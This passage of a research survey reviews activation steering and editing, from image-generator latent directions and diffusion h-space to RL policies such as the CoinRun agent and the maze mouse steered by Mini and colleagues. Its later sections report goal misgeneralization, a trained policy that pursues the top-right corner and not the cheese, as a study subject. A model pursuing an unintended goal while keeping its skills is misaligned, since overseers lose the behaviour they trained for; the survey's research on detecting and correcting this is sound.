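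How far a vector could change an image depended on the category. One colour vector turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red. Jahanian and colleagues suspected that this was because sports cars come in many colours in the training photographs and fire engines rarely do. To test this, they compared how much each category varied in the photographs with how far the vectors could change the generated images. The correlation was 0.59 for brightness, 0.39 for vertical position, 0.37 for zoom and 0.28 for horizontal position. All four are statistically significant, but variety in the training data explains at most about 35% of the variance in how far the images could be changed (0.59², for brightness), and only about 8% for horizontal position.

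An experiment with handwritten digits gives more direct evidence that the training data matter. Adding transformed copies of the digits to a DCGAN's training set reduced the error of the edits, and training the generator and the vector together reduced it further. Both methods failed on CIFAR10, a more complicated set of images, where joint training did worst. The generator's design also matters, since StyleGAN could make faces green even though its training data had no green faces.

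The group also replaced the fixed vector with a small network that computed each step from the current position. In Reed and colleagues' analogy experiments, computed steps had been much more accurate than a fixed vector for rotation. For zooming in BigGAN, the computed steps came closer to the requested size, but the fixed vector kept the pictures more realistic.

### Directions in diffusion models

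Diffusion models later displaced GANs as the leading image generators. A diffusion model starts from noise and runs the same network many times, removing a little noise at each step. The initial noise has as many numbers as the image, so it is less obvious where to add a vector than in a GAN.

In 2022, Kwon, Jeong and Uh chose to edit the activations of a diffusion model's bottleneck, the narrow middle layer between the part that shrinks the image and the part that enlarges it. They called these activations h-space. Their method, Asyrp, replaces the activation h with h + Δh during the steps that set an image's high-level content, according to *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023).

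Each denoising step adds two terms, both computed from the network's prediction of the noise. One estimates the finished image, and the other puts most of the noise back. Asyrp uses the edited activation only for the first. The formulas in *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) suggest that this is because an edit to both terms would nearly cancel, since the predicted noise has a minus sign in the first and a plus sign in the second. For example, in a step that raises the image's share of the variance from 50% to 52%, changing a predicted noise value by 1 changes the next image by 0.72 if only the first term uses the change, but by 0.03 if both do.

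Asyrp trains a small extra network to produce Δh instead of simply adding a difference vector. When *CASL* (2026) used Asyrp as a baseline, it trained this network on 100 images and defined each change by a pair of text prompts. Fixed vectors also work in h-space. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) added a difference vector to the bottleneck activations at every step and made a face smile, as White had done with a VAE.

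*Concept Sliders* (2023) moved the edit from the activations to the weights. A slider is a low-rank adapter, which changes a weight matrix slightly by adding the product of two thin matrices. A rank-4 adapter for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix needs 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Training uses pairs of images from before and after a change, and adjusts the adapter so that the model denoises the "before" image well with the adapter subtracted and the "after" image well with it added. Users can then multiply the adapter by a coefficient, as with a steering vector. The same method can transfer a direction from StyleGAN, because StyleGAN can generate the image pairs.

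Such controls may still be useful for diffusion models that accept text, even though users can ask for a change in words. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) distinguishes the quality of the images a model can produce from a user's ability to obtain a particular one. In its user study, people were consistently poor at steering text-to-image models toward what they wanted. Simple alternative controls, optimized by reinforcement learning on one model, worked substantially better.

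## 2017–2022: Policies built for vector arithmetic, and trained policies edited from inside

An edit to an image generator affects a single picture, but a policy runs at every time step, and each action changes the next observation. An edited agent can therefore drift into situations the original policy would never have met. Success is easier to measure than with pictures, though, because the agent either completes its task or fails.

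Before 2023, researchers tried to steer policies in two ways. Some trained a policy to take a task vector as an extra input, and designed the training so that adding and subtracting these vectors would give sensible results. Others changed something inside a policy that already worked. Most of the policies came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely.

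### Analogies between tasks

In *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Oh, Singh and colleagues tried to train an agent to carry out tasks it had never practised. The agent moved around a 3D world based on the game Minecraft. Each task combined an action and an object, such as "visit pig" or "pick up sheep", and the agent practised only some combinations. For example, it visited sheep and transformed them into ice, but never picked one up.

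A small network turns each task into an embedding φ, which sets some of the weights of the policy. Nothing in the network's design makes these embeddings add up, because it multiplies a vector for the action by a vector for the object, number by number. Oh and colleagues therefore added an analogy objective to the training, inspired by the deep visual analogy-making of Reed and colleagues. With Δ(A, B) = φ(A) − φ(B), it consists of three penalties:

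- |Δ(A, B) − Δ(C, D)|², if A is to B as C is to D
- max(0, 3 − |Δ(A, B) − Δ(C, D)|)², if it isn't
- max(0, 3 − |Δ(A, B)|)², if A and B are different tasks

The first penalty makes the difference between visiting and picking up the same for every object. The other two penalties prevent the network from satisfying it by giving every task the same vector. Suppose "visit pig" is (0, 0), "pick up pig" is (3, 0) and "visit sheep" is (0, 4). The first penalty then pulls "pick up sheep" toward (3, 4), even though the agent has never tried that task.

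The table gives success rates on new tasks. On tasks the agent had practised, it succeeded at least 97.5% of the time with or without the analogies.

| New tasks | Without analogies | With analogies |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of action and object | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| "Interact with" a new object | 2.2% | 99.7% |
| New numbers of repetitions | 24.9% | 94.5% |

In the second test, "interact with" meant picking up sheep, pigs and cats but transforming horses, boxes and creatures called greenbots. The agent practised this on four of the six and then had to do it with cats and greenbots. It had no way of finding out which group a cat belonged to, so the researchers supplied that information through analogies. For example, visiting a sheep is to visiting a cat as interacting with a sheep is to interacting with a cat. The 99.7% is therefore good evidence that relations between task vectors can guide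 a policy's behaviour, but the agent didn't discover those relations itself.

Training thus built in the arithmetic, which applied to whole vectors. Nobody added or subtracted vectors while the agent was running. The agent received the name of the new task, and the network computed the embedding. The paper states no safety aim, and its motivating examples are robots doing unfamiliar chores in a new house.

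### Plan vectors that add up

Two years later, Devin, Geng and colleagues (2019) did add task vectors at run time, in *Plan Arithmetic*. They cited king − man + woman as an example of the structure they wanted for robot skills.

Their policy imitates a demonstration. An encoder g looks at the first and last observations of a stretch of behaviour and produces a "compositional plan vector", which should represent what got done in between. The policy then chooses its action aₜ from the current observation oₜ and a difference of two plan vectors:

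π(aₜ | oₜ, g(first and last observation of the demonstration) − g(o₀, oₜ)).

The first vector represents the whole task and the second represents the agent's progress since its own first observation, o₀. Their difference should represent what is left to do. Suppose the task is to take a red cube out of a box and put a yellow one in. Once the red cube is out, subtracting the vector for "red out" should leave the vector for "yellow in". When the agent has finished, the difference should be close to zero.

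Addition gives the same result in any order, so the sum can't record which step comes first. The policy has to infer the order from the scene, for example by learning that the yellow cube only fits once the box is empty. Because the encoder receives only the first and last observations, a task such as lifting a block and putting it back in the same place has no useful vector.

A second ingredient encourages parts to sum to wholes. Training splits a demonstration at some time t, adds the vectors of the two parts, and compares the sum with the vector of the whole and with the vector of some other demonstration. The loss is

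max(0, |sum − whole| − |sum − other| + 1),

which is zero only if the sum is closer to the right vector than to the wrong one by at least 1. If the two distances are 0.5 and 2, the loss is zero, and if they are 0.5 and 1, it is 0.5. A third ingredient, the pair loss, pulls together the vectors of two demonstrations of the same task. The training data don't say which tasks or steps a demonstration contains.

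Devin and colleagues tested the method in two simulated settings. In a crafting game, the agent had to combine five skills, such as chopping down a tree, building a house from the logs and making bread. In a pick-and-place setting, a robot arm moved four coloured cubes and a box with a lid. To test addition, they gave the policies the sum of the vectors from two separate demonstrations, a kind of input the policies had never received in training, and counted a success if the agent completed both tasks.

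The table gives success rates in percent. "2 + 2" means each demonstration used two skills. TECNet is an earlier imitation method that gives the policy one fixed vector for the whole task and subtracts nothing. The simplest baseline has no task vectors to add, so in the crafting game the researchers averaged the images of the two demonstrations.

| Method | Crafting, 1 + 1 | Crafting, 2 + 2 | Crafting, 4 + 4 | Pick-and-place, 1 + 1 |
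|---|---|---|---|---|
| All observations fed to one network | 29 | 24 | 5 | 6 |
| TECNet | 59 | 43 | 29 | 33 |
| Fixed task vector, both extra losses | 60 | 47 | 23 | 9 |
| Plan vectors, no extra losses | 31 | 30 | 5 | 52 |
| Plan vectors, pair loss only | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Plan vectors, both extra losses | 76 | 64 | 30 | 56 |

The complete method did best, although its lead over TECNet in the hardest crafting test was far smaller than the variation between training runs. Adding two vectors worked nearly as well as demonstrating the combined task. In the crafting game, the policy succeeded 64% of the time when given the summed vectors of two two-skill tasks and 73% when given a single four-skill demonstration. For the robot arm, the summed vectors of two one-skill tasks did slightly better than a two-skill demonstration, at 56% against 54%.

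The fifth row is the most informative, because its policies also choose their actions from a difference between plan vectors, yet they almost never completed two added tasks. When they followed a single demonstration with 16 skills, four times as many as in training, they succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 28% for the complete method. So a network can use task vectors well, and even subtract them in normal operation, without being able to use their sums. In the crafting game, that ability came from the loss that compares the sum of the parts' vectors with the vector for the whole task.

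A smaller experiment tested navigation in the first-person game ViZDoom, where each skill was reaching one of four waypoints. On tasks specified by adding the vectors for two one-waypoint tasks, plan vectors succeeded 91% of the time and TECNet 48%.

Like Oh and colleagues, the researchers built the arithmetic in, worked with whole vectors (of 512 numbers in the crafting game), and did not state safety as an aim. Both methods require training the policy from the start with an input for the task vector, so neither can redirect a finished policy that lacks this input, or one that ignores it and pursues an unintended goal.

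### Blinding a CoinRun agent to chosen objects

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues edited a policy that nobody had designed to be edited. The policy plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a randomly generated level, avoiding buzzsaws and moving enemies, to collect a coin at the end. The fully trained agent failed about one level in 200. Goh, who had looked for "atoms" in latent vectors three years earlier, was a coauthor.

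Besides the policy, the network outputs a value, which is roughly its estimate of the chance that the agent will finish the level. Hilton and colleagues calculated how much each activation in the third of five convolutional layers contributed to this value. They averaged the slope of the value along the path from zero to the actual activation, then multiplied that average by the activation. Using only the slope at the actual activation is simpler but can mislead. Suppose the value rises by 0.1 for every unit of activation up to 2 and then stays flat. At an activation of 5 the slope is zero, so the contribution would appear to be zero. The average slope is 0.04, and multiplying it by 5 gives 0.2, the full amount by which the activation has raised the value.

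They collected these contributions from a few thousand moments of play and used a standard factorization method to reduce the layer's 32 channels to a few directions. They then looked at which parts of the screen each direction responded to most strongly. One responded to buzzsaws, another to coins, and another to enemies moving left.

If the agent uses the buzzsaw direction to detect buzzsaws, removing that direction should make the agent run into them. To remove a direction, the researchers projected it out of the next layer's weights, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had projected a gender direction out of word vectors. This has the same effect as removing the direction from the activations that reach that layer. Each direction was close to a single channel, so each edit roughly amounted to disconnecting one channel.

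They tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed because of each kind of collision.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
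| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made failures from buzzsaws about 34 times as common but barely affected other failures, which general damage to the network can't explain. The second edit was less specific, since it also increased collisions with enemies moving right. Enemies in CoinRun can turn around, so the agent may have failed to notice an enemy moving left and hit it just after it turned.

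The last row shows that the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. If it had removed all information about them, the agent should have failed as often as when the buzzsaws were invisible. The edit raised the failure rate only about 39% of the way to that level. Repeating the procedure raised it no further than about 50% of the way without harming other abilities, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Gonen and Goldberg had found the same kind of leftover information in word vectors, but here it affects the agent's behaviour.

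Whether such directions exist may depend on how varied the training is. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels and had two researchers judge how many of the directions in each agent made sense. On average, the researchers accepted about 20% of the directions in agents trained on 100 levels and about 84% in agents trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues called the ratings subjective and the link to variety highly unproven. If the link is real, the method would work better on policies that have learned general skills than on ones that have memorized their training levels.

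Of the works in this section, this paper comes closest to the concerns of AI safety. Its authors expected reinforcement learning to play a part in increasingly influential AI systems, and wanted to be able to examine such systems and understand how they might fail. They edited the model to check an interpretation, and the edits made the agent worse at its task. The paper ends with open questions, including whether editing could improve a model as well as degrade it.

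### Replaying recorded activity in a virtual rodent

Neuroscientists often test what a group of brain cells does by silencing or stimulating it. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a simulated rat. The rat's policy controlled 38 joints and other moving parts and had learned four tasks, one of which was to tap a ball twice with a forepaw, 0.8 seconds apart.

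Merel and colleagues silenced units by fixing them at their average activity. Silencing 64 units in the layer nearest the output disrupted a spinning jump that one of the rats used to reach the ball. Silencing units in the core, an earlier part of the network, left the jump intact, but the rat sometimes missed the ball.

To stimulate a layer, they recorded its activity each time the rat performed a particular movement, averaged the recordings moment by moment, and wrote the averaged sequence into the layer while the rat was doing something else. This sometimes made the rat spin in the middle of the tapping task. It worked more reliably in layers close to the output, and the effect also depended on the rat's posture at the time.

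Averaging activations over many examples of a behaviour is one of the two steps in computing a difference vector. But Merel and colleagues replaced the layer's state with a sequence that changed over time, instead of adding a fixed vector to it. They found the effect in an already trained policy while studying how networks control movement. Similar experiments continue in that field. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) describes multiplying the output of chosen groups of units in trained models of a walking rat by a factor between 0 and 1, without retraining.

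### Matching units to movements by frequency

Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, were inspired by experiments in which electrically stimulating a monkey's motor cortex produced meaningful movements. Their method, Policy Dissection, searches a trained policy for single units that a person can stimulate to make a robot turn, brake or jump. The paper also cites GAN Dissection, which had switched units on and off in image generators.

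The method first runs the policy for about five episodes and records the activity of every unit, along with measurements such as the robot's speed, height and rate of turning. It cuts each recording into overlapping windows of 64 time steps and calculates how strongly each frequency is present in each window. The result is a spectrogram, S. For a measurement s, the method picks the unit z with the smallest average value, over the episodes, of

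|S(z) − S(s)|.

Comparing frequencies works even when one signal lags the other. Suppose a robot's height follows sin t and a unit's activity follows cos t. Their correlation over whole cycles is zero, but their spectrograms are nearly identical. The unit might well be driving the movement, since cos t is the robot's vertical velocity.

To use the unit, the method overwrites its output with a constant,

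v = cρ, where ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π,

for as long as the movement should last. Here p is the average difference in phase between the unit and the measurement. If they rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1, and if they move in opposite directions, p is π and ρ is −1. For the unit in the example, p is π/2 and ρ is 0, so the formula gives no indication of which way to push. The strength c usually comes from trial and error.

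A frequency match is only a correlation, and some unit will always match best, even if only by chance. The evidence that the chosen units matter comes from stimulating them, which Li and colleagues did in simulations of several robots. Stimulation made a four-legged "ant" spin or stop. It also made Cassie, a two-legged robot trained only to move forward, crouch, jump and do a backflip. The backflip required stimulating three units at once, for height, pitch and knee force, and the researchers had to set by hand when it should end.

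They also compared stimulation with ordinary control on ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose policy already accepted commands to turn. When the command was set to zero and an automatic controller adjusted one unit instead, the robot followed a target heading about as precisely as it did with ordinary commands, but responded slightly more slowly. Another four-legged robot had learned to walk over rough ground with no view of its surroundings. In an environment full of obstacles, it covered an average distance of 6.6 on its own and 16.9 when a person steered it by stimulating units. A robot with a camera that had trained among the obstacles reached 18.6.

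### Driving with a person in the loop

The main test of safety was simulated driving. The agents learned on 50 maps with light traffic and no obstacles, and the researchers tested them on 20 new maps with about three times as many cars, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five licensed drivers took turns helping. In one condition, they took over the steering and throttle when they saw trouble ahead. In the other, they pressed a key that stimulated a unit, which made the car brake or change lanes while the policy kept driving.

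| Driver | Reached destination | Collision cost per trip | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agent alone | 75% | 3.37 | 0 |
| PPO agent, person takes over | 92% | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| PPO agent, person stimulates units | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| SAC agent alone | 75% | 5.75 | 0 |
| SAC agent, person takes over | 90% | 0.42 | 26.5 |
| SAC agent, person stimulates units | 95% | 0.80 | 2.9 |
| Person alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.6 |

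These results are impressive, but much of the credit belongs to the people who noticed the danger and decided how to respond. A person driving alone reached the destination just as often. Stimulation let people pass their decisions to the policy with little effort. The last column exaggerates how little intervention this took, because it counts only the steps in which someone pressed a key, while the stimulation could continue for longer. Stimulation also wasn't always safer than having a person take over, since the SAC agent collided more often with it.

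Li and colleagues found the units in trained policies and changed one or a few of them at a time. One stated aim was safety, by which they meant avoiding crashes in unfamiliar traffic. They acknowledged that the method has no theoretical guarantee, and they had tested it only on policies that take a list of measurements as input and control continuous movements, not on policies that take images as input or have discrete actions.

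The maze policy that Mini and colleagues steered the following year is of that untested kind, as it sees an image and chooses among five actions. They tried to change where the agent was heading, whereas removing a direction in CoinRun changed what the agent could detect, and Policy Dissection changed how a robot moved. Mini and colleagues named *Understanding RL Vision* among the few earlier attempts to interpret policy networks, but cited none of the other work from 2017 to 2022 described here.

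## 2023: Steering a maze-solving policy with difference vectors

Mini and colleagues steered a maze policy that was already known to have learned the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had trained it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to show that this can happen even when an agent's reward is correct.

The experiments use Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. In the game Maze, a mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which normally lies in a random square. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the cheese always lay in the top-right corner during training. When they tested the agent with the cheese in random squares, it ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner.

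They distinguish such goal misgeneralization from capability failure, in which an agent gets stuck or moves aimlessly in new surroundings. An agent that keeps its skills is potentially more dangerous because it can use them to bring about very bad outcomes.

Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the new environment, and its path τ must on average satisfy

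p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

The left side is the path's probability averaged over agents that each pursue some goal, and the right side is its probability averaged over policies not optimized for any goal. The group computed both for a small grid world. An agent that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for one that got stuck after its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the evidence from Maze is just that the agent keeps walking to the corner.

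The cause is that "reach the cheese" and "reach the top-right corner" earned the same reward in every training maze, so nothing favoured the intended goal, and the corner may well be easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues tested this by placing the cheese randomly within a top-right region and varying the region's size. The agent got better at reaching cheese in random places as the region grew, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent learned to run to the end and often skipped a coin placed elsewhere. Moving the coin to a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

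More varied training is therefore the obvious remedy when someone knows in advance what to vary, but steering is more interesting when a policy has already learned the wrong thing.

### What the policy does in new mazes

Langosco's group had trained a series of maze networks with the same design, placing the cheese for network n in a random free square among the top-right n × n squares. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5. It has about 3.5 million parameters and was trained on 100,000 mazes until it reached the cheese in almost every one.

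The network receives a 64 × 64 pixel colour picture of the whole maze. It has no memory, so its activations depend only on the current picture. It can move in four directions or do nothing. The mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, and walls fill the rest of the picture around the smaller ones. No maze contains a loop, so exactly one shortest path connects any two squares.

Training must have taught the policy something about cheese as well as the corner, because a mouse that went straight to the corner square of the 5 × 5 region would often have missed the cheese. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes went to the top right, and in a few cases settled somewhere else.

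To find out what decides this, the group looked at mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner divide. In their first report, a March 2023 post, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 8,000 mazes and used it to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 2,000 others. The predictions were right in 83.3% of them, compared with 69.1% for always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese.

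The regression used four distances. The mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the top-right corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line. The coefficient for the fourth distance, from the decision square to the corner region, had the opposite sign to the one the group expected. They later concluded that this sign was probably a statistical artefact, since the distances are correlated.

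The October 2023 paper by Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 5,000 mazes with only the first three distances, and left out each distance in turn.

| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| Without straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
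| None (always predict success) | 71.4% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner clearly matters most, but the group was more interested in the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. A policy that only maximized reward would depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not on how close it looked, so an effect of straight-line distance would mean that visual closeness attracts the mouse. The evidence for this is thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance makes a difference of only 0.7 percentage points. The paper describes the sign of its coefficient as stable, but lists it as +0.52 in a regression on six distances and −0.52 in the regression on three. In several of the other networks, the coefficient was zero or nearly zero.

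Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. The regression is better evidence that behavior depends on the situation than that the network has several goals. A single rule, under which cheese attracts the network less the farther the cheese is from the corner, would produce much the same statistics. Telling these explanations apart requires looking inside the network.

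### The cheese vector

The layer the group edited has 32,768 numbers, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that roughly preserves the layout of the picture. The group tried the edit at every available layer and picked this one because the effect looked interesting.

To compute the cheese vector for a maze, they drew the maze twice with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without. They ran the network on both pictures and subtracted:

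v = (activation with cheese) − (activation without cheese).

Then they let the mouse walk through the maze with the cheese in place. At every step, they subtracted v from the activation at this layer, and the remaining layers then determined the action. The vector v comes from a single pair of inputs, and subtracting it is the same as adding it with a coefficient of −1.

At the starting square, subtracting v from the activation with cheese leaves the activation without cheese, so the policy must behave as if the cheese weren't there. This may not hold at other squares, because the activations change with the mouse's position but v stays the same. Suppose the layer's activation had only two numbers. At the start they are (4, 1) with cheese and (1, 1) without, so v is (3, 0). At a square close to the cheese they might be (6, 2) with it and (2, 1) without it. Subtracting v there gives (3, 2),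 which matches neither.

The edit worked in most of the 100 mazes the group tested. At the decision square, the median probability of turning toward the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of turning toward the top right rose a lot, while the probability of doing anything else barely changed. Subtracting the vector noticeably raised the probability of heading for the cheese in only one maze, by 0.005. These probabilities are for one action at one square, not whole journeys. But since the mazes have no loops, a mouse that takes the other path can reach the cheese only by turning back.

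To test whether any large enough disturbance would stop the mouse from finding the cheese, Mini and colleagues added random numbers of about the same size as the entries of the cheese vector. The resulting policy was partly incoherent, with no clear path to anywhere, whereas subtracting the cheese vector left the mouse able to navigate. This makes general damage an unlikely explanation, although the published control is a picture of a single maze. The comparison may also be too harsh, because the cheese vector is zero over much of the grid, and random numbers across the whole grid would disturb far more of the network.

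A cheese vector computed in one maze usually had no effect in another. It worked only if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, or within about two squares of it, though the walls could be entirely different. By comparison, Hilton and colleagues removed the same direction at every position in a CoinRun agent, which blinded it to buzzsaws anywhere on the screen.

The group had also expected that adding the vector would make the mouse seek cheese more. It did almost nothing.

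The null result matters for safety because this policy neglects the cheese, so a repair would have to make it seek cheese more often. Adding the cheese vector doesn't help, and subtracting it makes the neglect worse.

### The top-right vector

Finding one vector that works could be luck. Turner, who supervised the project, had looked for others in the same network in January 2023 and failed, but he described a second one in a post on 31 March. The idea for it came from Peli Grietzer, another member of the group, who had observed that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze has an open path to the extreme corner of the picture.

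Turner drew a maze twice, with the mouse at the start and the cheese in the same place. In one version he opened a corridor to the extreme top-right corner, and the other was the original maze. The top-right vector is the activation for the maze with the corridor minus the activation for the original. (The formula printed in the October paper subtracts in the opposite order, but the paper's illustration agrees with the post.)

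Adding this vector in the original maze, where the corridor is closed, made the mouse go to the highest reachable square on the right. This helped in mazes where the unedited policy stopped short of the corner. Turner tried several coefficients in maze 0, the group's most-used example.

| Coefficient | Effect in maze 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Small changes |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top-right corner |
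| 5 | Mouse in the right-hand column goes up instead of down |
| 10 | Policy mostly intact, with more upward moves in the right-hand column |
| 20 | Mouse tends to go down or left from every square |

As the coefficient increases, the effect grows, then levels off, and finally the policy's behavior becomes nonsensical. Xu and colleagues later measured much the same pattern in language models. It is still surprising that the policy tolerates ten times the vector, since nobody trained it on edited activations.

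The vector had less effect in small mazes, and in one of the smallest, maze 1, it had none. It transferred between mazes more easily than the cheese vector. The vector from maze 0 sent the mouse to the corner of maze 2, but in maze 28 it produced something more like "go up, then right", and the mouse didn't quite reach the corner. In a much larger maze, the vector from maze 1 attracted the mouse to the centre.

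This last failure suggests that the vector encodes a position in the picture rather than the general idea of a top-right corner. Maze 1 is only 3 × 3 squares and sits in the middle of the picture, surrounded by walls, so its top-right corner is close to the centre of the picture, where the mouse went in the larger maze.

Subtracting the top-right vector had practically no effect. Both vectors thus worked in one direction only, and Turner wrote that he didn't know why.

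When he subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme corner. In the October paper, Mini and colleagues say they were surprised that the vectors didn't interfere with each other. Their evidence consists of example mazes, and in the heading of the appendix on this result they claim only that the vectors "sometimes" don't interfere.

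Turner also tested the cheese vector on the other networks from Langosco's series, and it worked about equally well on nearly all of them. The exception was the network whose cheese had always been in the corner square, which never went out of its way for cheese and so had no cheese-seeking to remove. Results were ambiguous for the 2 × 2 network, because it rarely sought cheese, and less clean for the 14 × 14 network. Adding the vector increased cheese-seeking in maze 0 for the 6 × 6 network, though it had not for the 5 × 5 network.

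These checks rule out the possibility that the group happened to pick an unusual network. They are weaker evidence about policies in general, because all the networks have the same design and play the same game. Turner also judged success by looking at maps of the action probabilities, rather than repeating the 100-maze measurement for each network.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues next looked for the part of the layer that the cheese vector acts on. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values near the cheese and negative values elsewhere. When the group moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it. They inspected all 128 channels this way and found eleven that follow the cheese.

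A channel may track the cheese's position without influencing the mouse, so they tested the eleven channels by resampling. They replaced the channels' values with those from a different maze and ran the rest of the network. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the mouse's choice should change when the other maze has its cheese elsewhere, but not when the cheese is in the same place, however different the walls are.

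In 200 mazes, resampling the channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This gap is good evidence that the channels influence the mouse mainly through the cheese's position. The 11% means that the channels also carry other information that affects the mouse's actions.

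An earlier version of the test averaged the change in action probabilities over all free squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is less impressive. For the eleven channels, most of the change appears even when the cheese stays where it was. However, the average includes many squares where the mouse has only one sensible move, so it can hide a large change at the few squares that matter.

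The group also tried steering the mouse without a difference vector. They set one of the 256 numbers in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times its usual value near cheese, and left the other 32,767 numbers alone. The mouse often walked to the part of the maze corresponding to that number. Bau and colleagues had similarly added doors to generated images of churches by forcing units on at a chosen place. In both cases, the surroundings could prevent the edit from working. Some targets attracted the mouse reliably and others not at all, and in one of the three randomly generated mazes that the group showed, the mouse couldn't be steered.

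To measure this, the October paper uses a "normalized path probability". It takes the shortest path from the start to the target, multiplies the probabilities of the t moves along it, and takes the t-th root:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

A path with two moves of probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a score of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 when the group edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

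These probabilities apply to single moves, so they are not success rates of 65% and 70%. If every move had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would follow a ten-move path without deviating only 2.6% of the time, and at 0.647 only 1.3% of the time. Its chance of arriving eventually is higher, because it can pause or turn back and still get there. Nobody had measured how often the edit would bring the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right corner of the largest mazes, but in a discussion of the March post, one of the researchers guessed about half the time for the top-left and about 14% for the bottom-right.

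Targets were harder to reach the further they lay from the path between the start and the top-right corner. Averaged over squares at the same distance, the normalized probability fell from about 0.9 on the path to below 0.3 at 25 steps away. The edits still raised it above the unedited policy's level at every distance. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have ways of detecting cheese that the group hadn't found. Hilton and colleagues had run into the same problem when they tried to blind a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws.

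Dedicated channels like these may develop because the game has only one thing to collect. In the Procgen game Heist, an agent collects up to three keys and a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found that a policy for this game used the same channels for every target and varied how active they were.

### Whether the vector changes a goal or hides the cheese

The group first described the cheese vector as an edit to the policy's goals. Grietzer soon suggested that subtracting it only stops the network from detecting cheese at one place in the picture. The mouse would then ignore the cheese for the same reason that it ignores an empty square, and its goals would be unchanged.

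Most of the evidence fits this reading. The vector works only when the cheese is where it was when the group computed the vector, whereas a vector that reduced a general desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is. Adding the vector does little, which may be because the network already detects the cheese and strengthening the signal adds nothing. Mini and colleagues also compared the unedited policy in a maze without cheese to the edited policy in the same maze with cheese. The two behaved almost identically in mazes 0 and 12 but differed in maze 7.

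The network's design makes this similarity less surprising. Each convolution passes information only to nearby positions. According to a footnote in the March post by Mini and colleagues, cheese in the middle of the picture can affect only a 10 × 10 patch of a 16 × 16 channel at this layer, and a pixel in the corner only a 5 × 5 patch. The cheese vector is therefore zero outside the patch around the cheese. While the mouse is too far away to affect that patch, its exact position doesn't change the values there. Subtracting the vector then leaves exactly the activation of a maze without cheese, as it does at the start.

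By this reasoning, the edit is certain to hide the cheese if the mouse's starting square and current square are both more than about ten grid positions from it, horizontally or vertically. Ten grid positions are roughly 16 squares in the largest mazes. If either square is closer, the match is only approximate, as in the example with two numbers. Maze 7, the exception, measures 5 × 5 squares, so the mouse is never far from the cheese.

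The top-right vector can be interpreted similarly. It is the difference between a maze with a corridor to the corner and one without, so adding it may make the network respond as if the corridor were there. A real corridor has the same effect on the mouse. Subtracting the vector would then remove a corridor that the original maze doesn't have, which would explain why nothing happens. The October paper suggests instead that the policy tracks how much priority to give the corner and that the vector raises this priority. No one has tested either interpretation directly, but it is easier to explain why the mouse went to the centre of a large maze if the vector represents a place.

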